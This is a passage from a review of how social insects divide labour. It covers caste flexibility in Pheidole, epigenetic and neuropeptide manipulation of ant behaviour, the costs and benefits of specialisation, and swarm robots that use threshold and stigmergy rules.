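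The objection weakens Wilson's claim that majors took up new kinds of task, but it doesn't explain the rise in activity. In *P. guilelmimuelleri*, one of his three species, majors were between 5% and 52% as active as minors, depending on the mix of workers. Watching more ants makes a measured rate more precise but shouldn't make it ten times higher. In *P. pallidula*, majors stayed about 65% as active as minors.

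The amount of brood doesn't easily explain the contrast between the species either. Sempo and Detrain gave 100 workers 60 eggs, larvae and pupae, or 0.6 per worker, while Wilson's groups of *P. pubiventris* had 0.5 per worker. But his groups had queens, which might have affected the majors.

In the South American *P. guilelmimuelleri*, majors are a reserve, while in the European *P. pallidula* they share most of the daily work. Body shape can't easily explain this difference, because the castes differ physically by almost the same amount in both species. A minor's head is 0.39 times as wide as a major's in *P. guilelmimuelleri* and 0.42 times as wide in *P. pallidula*.

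Still, *P. pallidula* does not clearly support the view that conditions decide what a worker does, because a drastic change in conditions hardly affected the majors. Nor does it fit a simple threshold model, in which neglected brood should have led more majors to tend it. Some of the inactive majors may already have been storing food for the colony. Up to 32% of this species' majors have swollen abdomens and store food this way, and Sempo and Detrain suggest that these majors stay inactive even when the workforce changes.

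### Making carpenter ant majors forage

Researchers can also separate body from behaviour by changing an adult's behaviour while its body stays the same. Simola, Graham and colleagues did this by altering how ants' cells use their genes (*Epigenetic (re)programming of caste-specific behavior in the ant Camponotus floridanus*, 2016).

A cell's DNA is wound around proteins called histones, like thread around spools. In a process called histone acetylation, enzymes attach small chemical tags called acetyl groups to the histones. Other enzymes remove them. Graham (2018), in *Epigenetic Mechanisms Governing Behavioral Reprogramming In The Ant Camponotus Floridanus*, explains that such tags affect how easily the cell's machinery can reach a stretch of DNA. The most relevant tag here, at one particular position on a histone, tends to increase the activity of nearby genes. Histone acetylation is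 "epigenetic" because it changes the activity of genes without changing the DNA sequence.

Florida carpenter ant minors normally do most of the foraging. When Simola and colleagues put ten majors with ten minors of the same age and withheld sugar for a day, the majors made only 28% of the foraging trips. But majors that went without sugar for more than nine days foraged as much as minors that had gone without it for one. Majors can therefore forage, and severe hunger alone can make them do so. Their larger size may explain part of the difference, since they might store about twice as much food.

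The researchers then injected trichostatin A, which blocks the enzymes that remove acetyl groups, into the heads of majors that had emerged as adults within the previous day. Each group of ten injected majors lived with ten untreated minors in a nest connected to an arena with sugar water. A camera photographed the arena every six minutes for ten days.

The treated majors foraged far more than majors injected with only the solvent, and about as much as the untreated minors. Thirty to fifty days after a single injection, the treated majors still foraged more than the controls and included more scouts, the ants that find food before any nestmate has returned with some.

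Two further experiments help link the effect to acetylation. When the injection also contained C646, a drug that blocks an enzyme that adds acetyl groups, the majors largely failed to forage. The researchers also used short pieces of RNA to roughly halve the brain's output of the gene for Rpd3, one of the enzymes that remove the groups. This again made majors forage like minors, so the foraging is less likely to be an unrelated side effect of trichostatin A.

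However, the camera recorded ants entering the arena, not how much food they brought home, so the experiments show that majors became more inclined to forage, but not that they foraged as well as minors. C646 may also affect more than foraging. When Libbrecht, Nadrau and Foitzik fed it to colonies of another ant species, the colonies lost their daily rhythm of activity (*A Role of Histone Acetylation in the Regulation of Circadian Rhythm*, 2020). Simola and colleagues found no sign that C646 slowed carpenter ants' trips or increased their deaths, but that does not rule out subtler effects.

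### A few days after emergence

Graham reports that the injections worked on majors up to five days old but not on ten-day-old majors. In untreated ants, majors and minors clearly differed in foraging by the age of 14 days, so the sensitive period ends at about the time this difference normally becomes established.

The evidence on older majors is not entirely consistent. Simola and colleagues fed ants valproic acid, another drug that blocks the removal of acetyl groups, starting when the ants were 25 to 30 days old. After a month, both majors and minors foraged more than untreated ants of their own caste, though no major became a scout. Graham, one of the study's lead authors, later wrote that such drugs had not increased foraging in mature majors. The injection experiments are better evidence for a sensitive period because they compared ages directly, but they don't rule out that some treatment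 could change older majors' behaviour.

Later work suggests why the treatment's effects last. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, describes a follow-up that found a central role for CoREST, a protein that represses genes in nerve cells. In Graham's account, the drug increased the activity of genes for CoREST and its partners in five-day-old majors but not in ten-day-old ones. It also sharply reduced the activity of a gene for an enzyme that counteracts juvenile hormone, which is more abundant in honey bee foragers than in nurses. Graham proposes that CoREST represses this gene, leaving the major with more of the hormone and a lasting tendency to forage.

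Normal development seems to use some of the same machinery. Tramtrack, one of CoREST's partners in Graham's study, helps direct an ant's caste identity late in the pupal stage, according to *Tramtrack acts during late pupal development to direct ant caste identity*. Simola and colleagues found that 160 genes already differed in activity between the brains of one-day-old majors and minors from one colony. These findings support a bias that begins before adulthood and becomes firmer over the next week or so. A major's large head grows during the same development, but it doesn't cause the major to stay at home.

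### Two signalling molecules in leaf-cutters

Leaf-cutter ants offer a more extreme test because their workers differ so much in size. Gilbert, Glastad and colleagues (2024) studied *Atta cephalotes* in *Neuropeptides specify and reprogram division of labor in the leafcutter ant*, a preprint of a paper that *Cell* published in 2025. They divided the workers by head width into four working categories rather than agreed castes: majors, which defend the colony; media, which collect leaves; minors, which care for the brood; and minims, which tend the fungus.

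The researchers looked for neuropeptides (the small signalling molecules that also affected brood care in clonal raider ants) whose levels differed between these groups. Majors had the most neuroparsin-A, and media had the most crustacean cardioactive peptide (CCAP). They raised the level of a neuropeptide by injecting it into an ant's head, or lowered the level by injecting short pieces of RNA that interfere with the neuropeptide's gene. Control ants received a scrambled peptide or RNA aimed at an unrelated gene.

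They then put each ant alone in an arena with fungus, pupae and pieces of leaf. They measured brood care by how often the ant carried one of four pupae to the fungus in 20 minutes, and leaf work by how often it moved a piece of leaf out of its compartment over 24 hours. The *p*-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect.

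| Workers | Treatment | Treated ants | Change compared with controls | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majors | Less neuroparsin-A | 10 | Carried more pupae | 0.005 |
| Media | Less neuroparsin-A | 13–15 | Carried more pupae | 0.0006 |
| Minors | More neuroparsin-A | 20 | Carried fewer pupae | 0.02 |
| Majors | More CCAP | 6 | Moved more leaf pieces | 0.002 |
| Minors | More CCAP | 36 | Moved more leaf pieces | 0.001 |
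| Media | Less CCAP | 24 | Moved fewer leaf pieces | 0.01 |

Untreated majors never carried pupae in this test, but majors with less neuroparsin-A carried about as many as untreated minors did. Lowering neuroparsin-A also made Florida carpenter ant majors carry more brood, in a test with nine ants per group. The groups were small, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain, but results in both directions are stronger evidence than a gain in one caste alone.

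The treatments changed more than one behaviour. Leaf-cutter majors bit less when their neuroparsin-A was reduced, and minors bit more when theirs was increased. Gene activity in the majors' brains also shifted towards the pattern typical of minors. So neuroparsin-A seems to affect a broader readiness to defend or to nurse. It may have a social function in bees too, since *The Neuropeptide Neuroparsin-A Regulates the Establishment of Dominance Hierarchy in Bumblebees* reports that the neuroparsin-A gene is more active in some brain cells of dominant workers.

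Carrying a pupa is only one part of brood care, so these results don't show that a major became a full nurse. Nor do they show that a minor became a leaf-cutter, because Gilbert and colleagues used leaves they had already cut. They did this because even untreated media would not cut leaves in the arena. In The Transmitter's *Neuropeptides reprogram social roles in leafcutter ants*, Glastad said that ants injected with CCAP did their best to cut leaves but weren't very good at it.

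That remark is informal evidence, but it is what we would expect if an ant had a bias towards a task without the right body for it. If Wilson was right that the smallest ants cannot cut tough leaves, no injection will let them do it. Penn Today's *What can tiny molecules in ants and naked mole-rats tell us* goes too far in saying that molecular signals can override the "blueprint" of body shape and size. The signals overrode a bias that usually goes with a certain body, but they did not change the body's physical limits.

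Wilson's *Pheidole* majors begin to nurse within an hour of losing the minors around them, but untreated leaf-cutter (*Atta*) majors did not tend pupae when left alone with them for about the first half-hour. When Gilbert and colleagues put minors in the arena with treated majors, either caged or free to walk about, the majors still carried pupae. These results suggest that *Atta* majors have a stronger bias against nursing, which the absence of minors does not quickly overcome. But the test was short and took place in an unfamiliar arena, so the majors might behave differently over days in a nest full of hungry larvae. The researchers also did not control the ants' ages.

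### Whether colonies do this themselves

Making a major worker forage by giving her a drug shows that a mechanism can change her behaviour, but not that colonies ever use that mechanism to redirect adult majors. Gilbert and colleagues also injected 100 nanograms of a neuropeptide, which may be far more than an ant's brain would release at once.

Simola and colleagues suggest that epigenetic control could help colonies adapt to famine or to predators that alter the mix of workers. Majors are sensitive for only a short period after they emerge, which makes this doubtful as an emergency response. If carpenter ant majors lived for a year and emerged at a steady rate, only about 1.4% of them would be five days old or younger at any time. A colony could still use the mechanism to change its workforce slowly, as new majors emerged.

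Neuropeptides are a more plausible route for quick changes in behaviour, because an adult's brain can release more or less of them as conditions change. Gilbert and colleagues argue that their results challenge the idea that worker behaviour comes only from development and interactions in the colony. But interactions may work partly by changing how much of these molecules the brain releases.

To find out whether colonies use such a mechanism, researchers would have to start by changing the colony. They could remove the minors from *Pheidole pubiventris* colonies, whose majors are known to respond, and measure whether the majors release less neuroparsin-A as they begin to nurse. In control colonies, they would remove the minors and then return them. They would then inject some majors with neuroparsin-A to keep its level up, and others with a scrambled peptide. If a fall in neuroparsin-A makes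 majors nurse, those injected with it should stay away from the brood, while those given the scrambled peptide should start nursing as usual. Since neuroparsin-A also affects biting, the researchers would need to check that the ants injected with it were not simply attacking everything they met.

Choppin, Feldmeyer and Foitzik (2021), in *Histone acetylation regulates the expression of genes involved in worker reproduction*, used a design of this kind to study reproduction. They removed the queens from colonies of *Temnothorax rugatulus*, which leads workers to develop their ovaries. They then fed the workers trichostatin A, C646 or only the solvent for the drugs, and examined their ovaries and gene activity after six weeks. The experiment combined the loss of a queen, which colonies also experience in nature, with drugs meant to interfere with the mechanism that might produce the workers'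 response.

Hunger could serve as the natural change in carpenter ants, since untreated majors forage after more than nine days without sugar. Researchers could compare acetylation in the brains of hungry and well-fed majors, then give C646 to some of the hungry ones. They would also have to track the ants' general activity, because C646 can disrupt daily rhythms and, at a high dose, suppresses scouting even in minors. If the treated majors still foraged, hunger must be able to change their behaviour without the acetylation that C646 blocks.

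## Whether specialists make a colony more efficient or more resilient

Most ant species have no majors. Their workers look alike, yet many keep to one job for days or weeks. Their jaws and heads are not adapted to that job, so it is less obvious what the colony gains when they specialise.

Dornhaus (2008), in *Specialization Does Not Predict Individual Efficiency in an Ant*, starts from Adam Smith's reasons for specialising: practice, less time lost in changing jobs, and the invention of machines. The last doesn't apply to insects. Practice is more plausible, although Gordon remarks that nobody has suggested an ant forages better because it never had to learn to tend larvae, and most ants do both in a lifetime. A worker could still improve at her current job the longer she stays in it. Changing jobs less often could also save time for any animal that has to walk from one job to the next.

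### Practice in ants and bees

Dornhaus marked 1,142 workers from 11 colonies of *Temnothorax albipennis*, a small ant from southern England, and filmed each colony for at least three hours in each of three situations. In one, she took the roof off the nest, so the ants had to carry their brood to a new nest. In another, she offered honey solution and dead flies after the colony had gone two weeks without food. In the third, the nest had no front wall, and the ants could build one from sand grains. The situations came at least a week apart, so an ant inclined to do two jobs had time for both.

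Dornhaus measured an ant's specialisation in a job as the share of its trips spent on that job, so an ant that did all four jobs equally often scored 25% for each. The measure of efficiency was the average duration of the ant's first two trips, with shorter trips counting as more efficient. Dornhaus found no relationship between specialisation and trip duration for carrying brood, honey or flies, and the most specialised collectors of sand grains were slower than the others.

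The fastest ant moved a piece of brood in 100 seconds and the slowest took 4,363, but the ants that did most of the work were not the quickest.

The brood result is the most convincing, because it is based on about 180 ants and because those that were quick on their first trip tended to be quick on their second. The other jobs involved fewer ants, and the first trip did not reliably predict the second, so two trips may be too few to reveal a modest advantage. A few hours of film also show little about how much practice an ant has had, since these workers can live for several years in the laboratory.

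Honey bees improve with practice. In *Lifetime learning by foraging honey bees*, Dukas and Visscher (1994) followed individual bees from their first foraging trips until they died. The net rate at which a bee collected food roughly doubled over her first week, about as long as the median forager lived. Gordon notes that they studied only one colony, but Dukas also found a fourfold rise over the first four days among bees foraging in the wild.

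The bees might have been getting stronger or trying harder rather than learning. To test this, Dukas (2008), in *Life history of learning*, trained new foragers to visit a feeder with unlimited sugar water 400 metres from the hive, where there was little to learn. Nine bees followed for eight days delivered food no faster at the end than at the beginning. That sample is small, but 26 bees with at least three days of records did not improve either. Learning therefore best explains most of the gain in the field.

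With a gain of this size, rotating foragers noticeably reduces the food a colony collects. Suppose a bee's rate rises steadily from 1 unit of food a day to 2 over a week. A bee that forages all week brings in 10.5 units. If two bees each forage for half the week, they bring in 8.75 units in total, a sixth less, because neither gets past 1.5 units a day.

The ants and the bees may differ less than they seem. Dornhaus chose tasks that researchers had thought especially likely to improve with learning, but she put the food and sand only 10 cm from the nest. An ant walking 10 cm to a pile of flies is more like a bee visiting a feeder than one searching a landscape for flowers.

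Specialising in one kind of load may bring no benefit, even for insects that forage over long distances. Santoro, Hartley and Lester (2019), in *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*, fitted common wasps from three colonies with radio tags and filmed the fluid, wood pulp or flesh they brought home. Among 848 foragers, those that concentrated on one kind of load made fewer trips a day, and the more specialised half had lifespans about 6% shorter than the rest. Santoro and colleagues suggest that specialists keep searching for a scarce item when a generalist would bring back something else.

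These effects were small, and in one colony specialists and generalists made about the same number of trips. Also, a wasp that dies young or makes few trips leaves a shorter record, which can look specialised by chance. Santoro and colleagues left out wasps with fewer than nine recorded loads, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Their results are better evidence against a large benefit of specialising than for a real harm. *Patterns of pollen and nectar foraging specialization by bumblebees over multiple timescales* reports that in bumblebees too, lifetime specialists in nectar or pollen made proportionally fewer foraging trips than generalists.

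### The cost of changing jobs

Smith's second reason, that specialists save the time lost in switching jobs, applies even if they don't become more skilled. If an ant works in spells of 20 minutes and takes 5 minutes to get from the brood to the nest entrance, she loses a fifth of her time by changing jobs after every spell, while an ant that stays in one place loses almost none. Switching may also take mental effort, if an ant has to adjust to a new job or spend time finding out which job to do next.

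Computer models suggest that a penalty for switching tasks can be enough for specialists to evolve. In *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model*, simulated colonies began with identical workers, and specialists evolved when workers had to be inactive for a time between tasks. Specialists sometimes evolved even when specialising had no direct benefit, if selection strongly favoured putting more workers on one task than on the other. *Implications of Behavioral Architecture for the Evolution of Self-Organized Division of Labor* used simple neural networks to control the workers, and in one example with no penalty for switching, specialisation stayed at zero.

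The models show that losses from switching tasks could explain specialists in species whose workers look alike, but they don't show that real losses are large enough. Dornhaus listed these losses among the things researchers still needed to measure.

### Handing work on

A colony can also gain from how it arranges the work, even if every worker is equally good at every task. In Jeanne's example, two people toss bricks up to the roof instead of carrying them up the ladder, so they don't have to lift their own weight on every trip. For a 75 kg person carrying 15 kg of bricks, body weight would be five sixths of the total load.

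In what biologists call task partitioning, several workers each do one stage of a job and pass the material on, as red harvester ants do with seeds. But this can leave faster workers waiting for slower ones. If a person on the ground can toss ten bricks a minute to someone on a roof who can stack only six, the first is idle 40% of the time. If either leaves and nobody takes over, the work stops.

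A colony also gains by leaving the most dangerous work until last, even if its workers have no special skills. Suppose each worker is due to spend 20 days on safe work in the nest and 10 days foraging, with a 10% chance of dying on each day outside. She begins an average of about 6.5 days of foraging in either order. The colony gets all 20 days of indoor work if she forages last, but an average of only 7 if she forages first, because she then has a 35% chance of surviving to work indoors.

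The common wasps partly fit this reasoning. Those that spent more time outside had a higher risk of death, and those that started foraging young had shorter lives. The second pattern is weaker evidence, because poor condition might cause wasps both to start early and to die early. Every worker in this division of labour also does both jobs, so the benefit is not an argument for keeping workers in one job for life.

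### Removing the ants that carry brood

Gordon argues that colonies withstand losses because their workers are interchangeable. McGregor and colleagues tested what happens when a Florida carpenter ant colony loses the ants that carry its brood. The species has large workers, called majors, and smaller ones, called minors. Minors did most of the carrying, and a minor's size did not affect how likely she was to carry brood.

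The researchers made two groups of 200 workers from each of six colonies and gave each group 50 larvae and 50 pupae. The nest floor had ten strips whose temperature they could control. One end was at 27 °C, which these ants prefer for their brood, and the rest was at 23 °C. At seven each morning the warm strip moved to the other end of the nest, and at eleven it moved back. Each afternoon for ten days, the researchers removed ants from both groups. They took every ant they had seen carrying brood in one group, and the same number of ants that had not carried brood in the other. Then they returned all the ants and watched for three more days.

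In the comparison groups, 7.4% of the workers did half of the carrying. These ants were specialists, but the most frequent carriers took as long over each item as occasional carriers. In the groups that lost their carriers, transport slowed and then stopped, as early as the third day in one group. By the tenth day, every group had had at least one observation session in which no ant moved any brood. When the carriers came back, transport resumed in all six groups, and about 92% of the ants that carried brood that day had done so before.

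McGregor and colleagues conclude that brood carrying is inflexible, but their figures suggest that it had some backup, though limited. On the first day, only about 6% of workers carried brood in any one session, yet the researchers had to remove an average of 37% of the workforce before transport stopped, so new carriers must have stepped in for several days. In the comparison groups, about 36% of workers carried brood at least once during the experiment. Regular and occasional carriers together therefore seem to have made up roughly a third of each group, and almost no other workers took up the job once those carriers were gone.

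The need may also have been too slight to prompt the remaining ants to move the brood. Brood left at its usual end of the nest was only 4 °C cooler than the ants prefer, and only for four hours a day. McGregor and colleagues suggest that flexibility matters less for this species because Florida's temperatures are stable and the nurses, which do most of the carrying, seldom die inside the nest. They did not test this explanation.

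Gordon's argument still holds for interchangeable workers, but the experiment shows that ants of similar size and shape may not be interchangeable. Most of the ants in these groups never carried any brood, so the colonies had spare workers, but those workers did not respond to this need.

### Idle ants as a reserve

In many social insect colonies, at least half the workers are inactive at any time. Biologists often suggest that these inactive workers are a reserve. Charbonneau, Sasaki and Dornhaus (2017) tested this in *Who needs ‘lazy’ workers?*, using 20 colonies of *Temnothorax rugatulus*. They removed the most active fifth of the workers from five colonies, the least active fifth from nine, and a random fifth from six.

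The most active fifth of the ants had spent about 42% of their time on activities such as foraging, brood care and grooming, compared with a colony average of 18%, and had accounted for nearly half of all activity. Within a week of their removal, the average was back near its old level, so the remaining ants must have raised their own average from about 12% to 18%. Many of the ants that became most active had been inactive or had wandered around the nest without an obvious task.

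When Charbonneau and colleagues removed the most inactive ants, no others became idle to replace them, even after two weeks. This makes it less likely that ants were becoming more or less active by chance. But the central result comes from only five colonies, and activity per ant recovered more fully than total activity because the colonies still had a fifth fewer workers.

In other species, idle workers don't always step in when active ones are lost. *Randomness as a driver of inactivity in social groups* describes experiments in which researchers removed the most active bumblebees before the colony needed more defence or temperature control. The remaining bees that were already active did more, while the idle ones stayed idle.

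A reserve also uses resources, because the colony has to rear and feed it. In simulations from *Lazy workers are necessary for long-term sustainability in insect societies* (Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues, 2016), colonies whose workers had varied response thresholds lasted longer than colonies whose workers all had the same one, because inactive workers took over from active ones. *Explaining workers’ inactivity in social colonies from first principles* notes that nobody seems to have measured how much a reserve benefits real colonies. Idle ants may have other uses, such as storing food, or may be too young to work well.

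### How long it takes to reassign workers

Spare workers could also help a colony reassign its labour faster, even if none of them has died. Radeva and colleagues examined this in their model of identical workers. In each round, a worker whose effort is needed stays at her task, and a worker who is not needed tries another. If she picks the next task at random, the time until every task has enough workers is at most proportional to

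(*T*/*c*) × (ln Φ + ln(1/δ)).

*T* is the number of tasks, and *c* is the number of workers divided by the number the tasks require. Φ is the number of places still unfilled at the start, and δ is the accepted chance of taking longer than the limit. Doubling *c* from 1 to 2, so that half the workers are spare, halves this limit. Colony size does not appear in the formula. A larger colony may have more places to fill, but ten times as many places adds only 2.3 to the sum in the second bracket.

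So if larger groups do better, as they did in clonal raider ants, the cause must be something this model leaves out. Radeva and colleagues mention steadier demand, fixed overhead shared among more workers, and benefits from specialists.

They also estimated upper limits for particular species. The table gives the number of rounds.

| Situation | Workers try tasks at random | Workers can tell which tasks need help | Workers can also tell how much help each needs |
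|---|---|---|---|
| Honey bees attacked by a predator | 708 | 10 | 6.3 |
| Honey bees after a change in food supply | 407 | 10 | 4.9 |
| *T. rugatulus* moving out of a damaged nest | 104 | 4 | 4 |
| *T. rugatulus* after a change in food supply | 43 | 4 | 2.7 |

If a round takes one minute, the bees under attack might need almost twelve hours to reassign themselves by trial and error, but no more than ten minutes if they can sense which tasks need help. These are worst cases based partly on guesses about demand. The contrast between the columns is more reliable than any single number, and it suggests that spare workers matter most when information is poor, because with good information reassignment is so fast that extra workers save little time.

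This model treats workers as identical, so it leaves out a drawback of specialists. When workers differ in skill, a colony has to get the right ants to each task as well as the right number. Radeva and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this version of the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method quickly finds the best solution in every large case. Colonies may do well enough with approximate solutions, but a poor match can do more harm the more their workers differ.

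### When specialisation should pay

A simple calculation brings these costs and benefits together. Suppose a specialist produces 1 + *g* units an hour where a generalist produces 1, but has nothing to do for a fraction *m* of her time because demand for her job is too low. The generalist always finds work but loses a fraction *s* of her time to changing jobs. The specialist does more when

(1 + *g*)(1 − *m*) > 1 − *s*.

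| Specialist's advantage in skill (*g*) | Generalist's time lost to switching (*s*) | Specialist does more if she is idle for less than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% of her time |
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Twice the output | 5% | 52.5% |

Specialisation should therefore be worthwhile when differences in skill are large, when switching takes a lot of time, or when demand is steady enough to keep specialists busy. Comparing an experienced honey bee forager with a beginner gives a case close to the last row. Wilson's leaf-cutters also differed greatly in how well they did the job, because their bodies differed. For the ants that Dornhaus filmed, *g* was close to zero or negative, so specialisation would be worthwhile only if switching took a lot of time or demand was very steady.

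Specialists suit steady demand only if the supply of workers is also steady. The carpenter ants' brood carriers could meet a predictable daily need, but the job depended on a limited group of ants. The risk that the job goes undone if those ants are lost is lower when other specialists can switch to it in an emergency, or when the colony has a reserve whose members will take it up.

The calculation also assumes that a worker's time is valuable to the colony. In *T. rugatulus*, workers spent about 60% of their time motionless. If a colony has that much labour to spare, a faster worker may just leave her nestmates with less to do, and selection for matching the best ant to each job could be weak.

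## Robots that divide work as ants do

In *Go to the Ant*, Parunak (1997) urged factory managers to keep some idle workers, though most managers would want to get rid of them as waste. An ant colony sends out many scouts that find nothing and some that never return, but it needs them because no ant knows where the next food will appear. Parunak worked on factory control software and looked to ants, termites, wasps and other animals for principles for building large systems out of many small programs. *Go to the Ant* is one of the founding texts for engineers who copy insect colonies. Another is *Swarm Intelligence* (1999), by Eric Bonabeau, Marco Dorigo and Guy Theraulaz, which turned models of insect behaviour into algorithms.

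Engineers argue for this approach first by pointing to the weaknesses of a central controller. If the controller fails, the whole system stops. Even when it works, other parts may have to wait for it, and the system can't grow beyond what the controller can handle. Programmers also tend to keep adding functions to it until it becomes hard to understand. Insect colonies have no central controller, and even a honey bee queen doesn't give orders.

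Small units are also cheaper to build, and losing one does little harm. Parunak adds that 100 agents with ten behaviours each require programming only 1,000 behaviours, yet can combine them in 10¹⁰⁰ ways. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most of those combinations may be useless or harmful, and nobody can test them all.

Agents in such a system sense only what is near them. This reduces the need for sensors and messages, and it can improve the result. In simulations of ants sorting their brood, an ant tends to pick up items unlike those it has recently passed and drop them among similar ones. If its memory is too long, it treats the whole nest as one place and can't sort at all.

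Parunak recommended creating an agent for each machine, each operator and each part in production, rather than for functions such as scheduling, transport and maintenance, so that the schedule would emerge from the agents' interactions. A scheduling agent would need detailed knowledge of every machine, so programmers would have to revise it whenever the factory changed. In AARIA, a factory system designed on this principle, a manager agent monitors the whole operation but can only raise warnings.

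These robot designs don't depend on the biology being right. Parunak remarks that for an engineer copying nature, "superficial correspondence is often sufficient". A threshold rule that fails to explain clonal raider ants might still run a team of robots well, and its success in robots would be only weak evidence about how ants divide work.

### Traces instead of messages

Stigmergy lets agents coordinate without sending messages. Parunak describes simulated ants that follow five rules: avoid obstacles, wander at random but favour the direction of any scent, lay scent while carrying food, pick up food on finding it, and drop it at the nest. Only loaded ants lay scent, so every trail leads to food, and ants that follow a trail strengthen it as they carry food back. When the food runs out, ants stop renewing the trail and the scent evaporates. The scent on the ground therefore serves as the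 colony's record of where food is, and no ant has to erase old trails.

Most robots can't lay or smell chemicals. *Teamwork in Self-Organized Robot Colonies* (Nouyan, Groß and colleagues, 2009) describes two substitutes. Robots can leave information on small radio tags, or some can act as beacons for the others. Tags are cheap, but a person or robot has to put them in place first. Beacons need no preparation, but they occupy robots that could be doing other work.

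Old information can also fade without a trail. In CASCADE, a conveyor system that Parunak helped develop, each section of conveyor is an agent that acts to keep its number of parts within limits. When it has too many, it passes some to a neighbour chosen by weighted lottery. A neighbour's weight rises each time it requests a part and falls each time it receives one, so old requests gradually lose their influence.

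### A threshold on a real robot

To use the threshold model, an engineer has to give the robot something to measure. In *The call of duty*, Krieger and Billeter (2000) used the energy stored in a nest. Teams of up to 12 physical robots had to maintain this energy by collecting food items from a foraging area. A robot used little energy while it waited in the nest, more when it moved and most when it carried food, so sending out too many robots was wasteful.

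Each waiting robot compared the nest's energy with its own threshold and went out to search if the energy was lower. Unlike larval hunger, the nest's energy falls as the need grows, so the robot with the highest threshold is the most ready to work.

Suppose three robots have energy thresholds of 90, 80 and 70 units. When the energy falls to 85, only the first goes out. If it doesn't bring back enough food, the second joins it once the energy is below 80, and the third once the energy is below 70. If all three had a threshold of 80, they would leave together and probably get in one another's way. Krieger and Billeter gave their robots different thresholds to avoid this.

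In teams of three, six and nine, the nest's energy stayed well above the lowest threshold, so it did not trigger the least ready robot to leave. With 12 robots the energy fell steadily, but it did not drop below zero in any experiment. Teams of three and six did better than a single robot.

*Ant-like task allocation and recruitment in cooperative robots* (2000), co-written by Laurent Keller, reports that groups of robots foraged more efficiently than single robots. The advantage shrank in larger groups, most probably because the robots obstructed one another. When food lay in clusters, groups did better if their members could recruit others to it.

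These experiments show that a simple rule can keep a team of real robots supplied. They varied the group size, the arrangement of food, and whether the robots shared information. They didn't include a team whose members all had the same threshold, so they don't show how much the variety of thresholds contributed.

The best thresholds also depend on the situation. *Adaptive foraging for simulated and real robotic swarms* describes a trade-off found in earlier work, in which thresholds that make robots slow to leave can reduce interference, but leaving quickly can help the swarm adapt.

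### Robots that change their own readiness

Other engineers let robots adjust their readiness as they work. Labella, Dorigo and Deneubourg, in *Self-Organised Task Allocation in a Group of Robots*, started from the common finding that each robot tends to retrieve less as its group grows. They wanted a group to find a suitable number of foragers by itself.

*Adaptive division of labour*, the Swarm-bots project's account of its own work, explains the method. Each second, a resting robot has a certain probability of leaving the nest. It brings home an object if it finds one within a time limit, and otherwise returns empty. Success makes it more likely to go out again, and failure makes it less likely. The robot doesn't have to measure the colony's needs or have information about what the others are doing.

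The project ran this program ten times on four physical robots built from LEGO. After 40 minutes, most robots had either a high or a low probability of leaving, with few in between. A robot counted as a "forager" if its probability was above 0.042 and as a "loafer" if it was below 0.007. On average, a forager therefore waits less than about 24 seconds before going out, and a loafer more than about 143 seconds. The clonal raider ants that always found prey and those that never did diverged in a similar way.

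In simulations with two to eight robots, the proportion of foragers rose when objects were plentiful and fell in larger groups. Other simulations tested every possible group of four from a set of six robots with top speeds from half to one and a half times normal. Faster robots were more likely to become foragers. Small differences in parts also made some of the physical robots more likely to forage. *Division of labor in a group of robots* (2006) notes that the group selects its best retrievers even though no robot has a record of any robot's abilities. The Weak Worker Hypothesis proposes the reverse, that the most vulnerable workers act first.

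However, the group's history can have lasting effects. In one simulation, the supply of objects rose eightfold after an hour. An hour later, the mix of foragers and loafers had been stable for more than 1,000 seconds, but it still differed from the mix in a group that had started with the richer supply. Testing the robots only from a fresh start would not have revealed this difference.

More recent work still uses both fixed and changing thresholds. *Temperament Engineering* (Hunt, 2026) cites work by Wu and Mathias in which a wide range of fixed thresholds let robots specialise without getting stuck in harmful states. It also cites work by Kazakova and colleagues in which swarms forgot the thresholds they had learned and took up new specialities when demand shifted. Hunt argues that fixed settings can be better when conditions change faster than robots can respond, or when the robots have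 no reliable signal to follow.

Threshold rules can also decide where robots work rather than which job they do. In *A learner-free swarm approximates the explore-exploit equilibrium allocation* (2026), an agent is recruited once the active share of its neighbours reaches a threshold. The foragers spread out over an area with richer and poorer parts until they approach the point at which none could do better by moving. They don't need to learn, or to bid for tasks as robots do in auction systems, the main alternative. But the rule doesn't distinguish between jobs, so it would not by itself determine whether a robot should inspect a machine or repair it.

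Threshold rules have been less successful in software that searches for good solutions to a problem. *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers* reports clear improvements over the original algorithm on only two of 17 standard tests, both of which had influenced the new algorithm's design.

### Teamwork between identical robots

Oster and Wilson argued that social insects could not form teams because they recognise castes but not individuals. Biologists have also debated whether a team needs members of different kinds. Nouyan and colleagues examined both questions with robots that had the same hardware and program and did not recognise one another.

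The robots had to bring home an object too heavy for one robot to move. It lay up to 2.4 metres from the nest, much further than a robot could see. Some robots therefore had to form a chain between the nest and the object while others followed the chain, gripped the object and pulled it home.

*Division of Labour in Self-Organised Groups*, an earlier report on the same work by Groß, Nouyan and colleagues, describes the rules. A robot that reaches the end of a chain has a fixed chance of joining it, and the last robot in a chain has a fixed chance of leaving. Chains grow and dissolve in different directions until one reaches the object. The last robot in that chain then stays in place, and other robots follow the chain to the object and start to pull. Pulling robots that can see the chain steer towards it, while the others sense which way the group is pulling and help.

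Nouyan and colleagues tested 70 combinations of distance and group size once each, using one to 12 physical robots. In 33 of these trials, the group was large enough to do the whole job, and 27 of those trials succeeded. In four of the six failures, a robot's gripper opened during transport, sometimes because its battery had run out. In one of the hardest successful trials, 12 robots brought the object home from 2.4 metres in about 15 minutes. On the way, the pullers lost sight of the chain and went in the wrong direction until another robot extended the chain towards them.

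The robots changed jobs often. The program had seven behaviours, and in 75% of cases a robot performed four or five of them during a trial. The median robot switched between behaviours about 14 times.

The experiment is strong evidence that teamwork doesn't require individual recognition or built-in differences. It doesn't show that ants work this way. Nor does it show that identical robots are better than specialists, because it had no mixed team for comparison. Each combination was tried only once, so the results give a rough idea of how reliable the method is.

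### When specialists evolve

People wrote the rules for all these robots, but Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues (2015) let the rules evolve in simulation in *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms*. They modelled the task on leaf-cutter ants that drop leaves from trees for other ants to carry home. Teams of four simulated robots had to fetch items from the top of a slope. The robots climbed at 1.5 cm a second, a tenth of their speed on flat ground, but an item dropped on the slope slid down at a metre a second.

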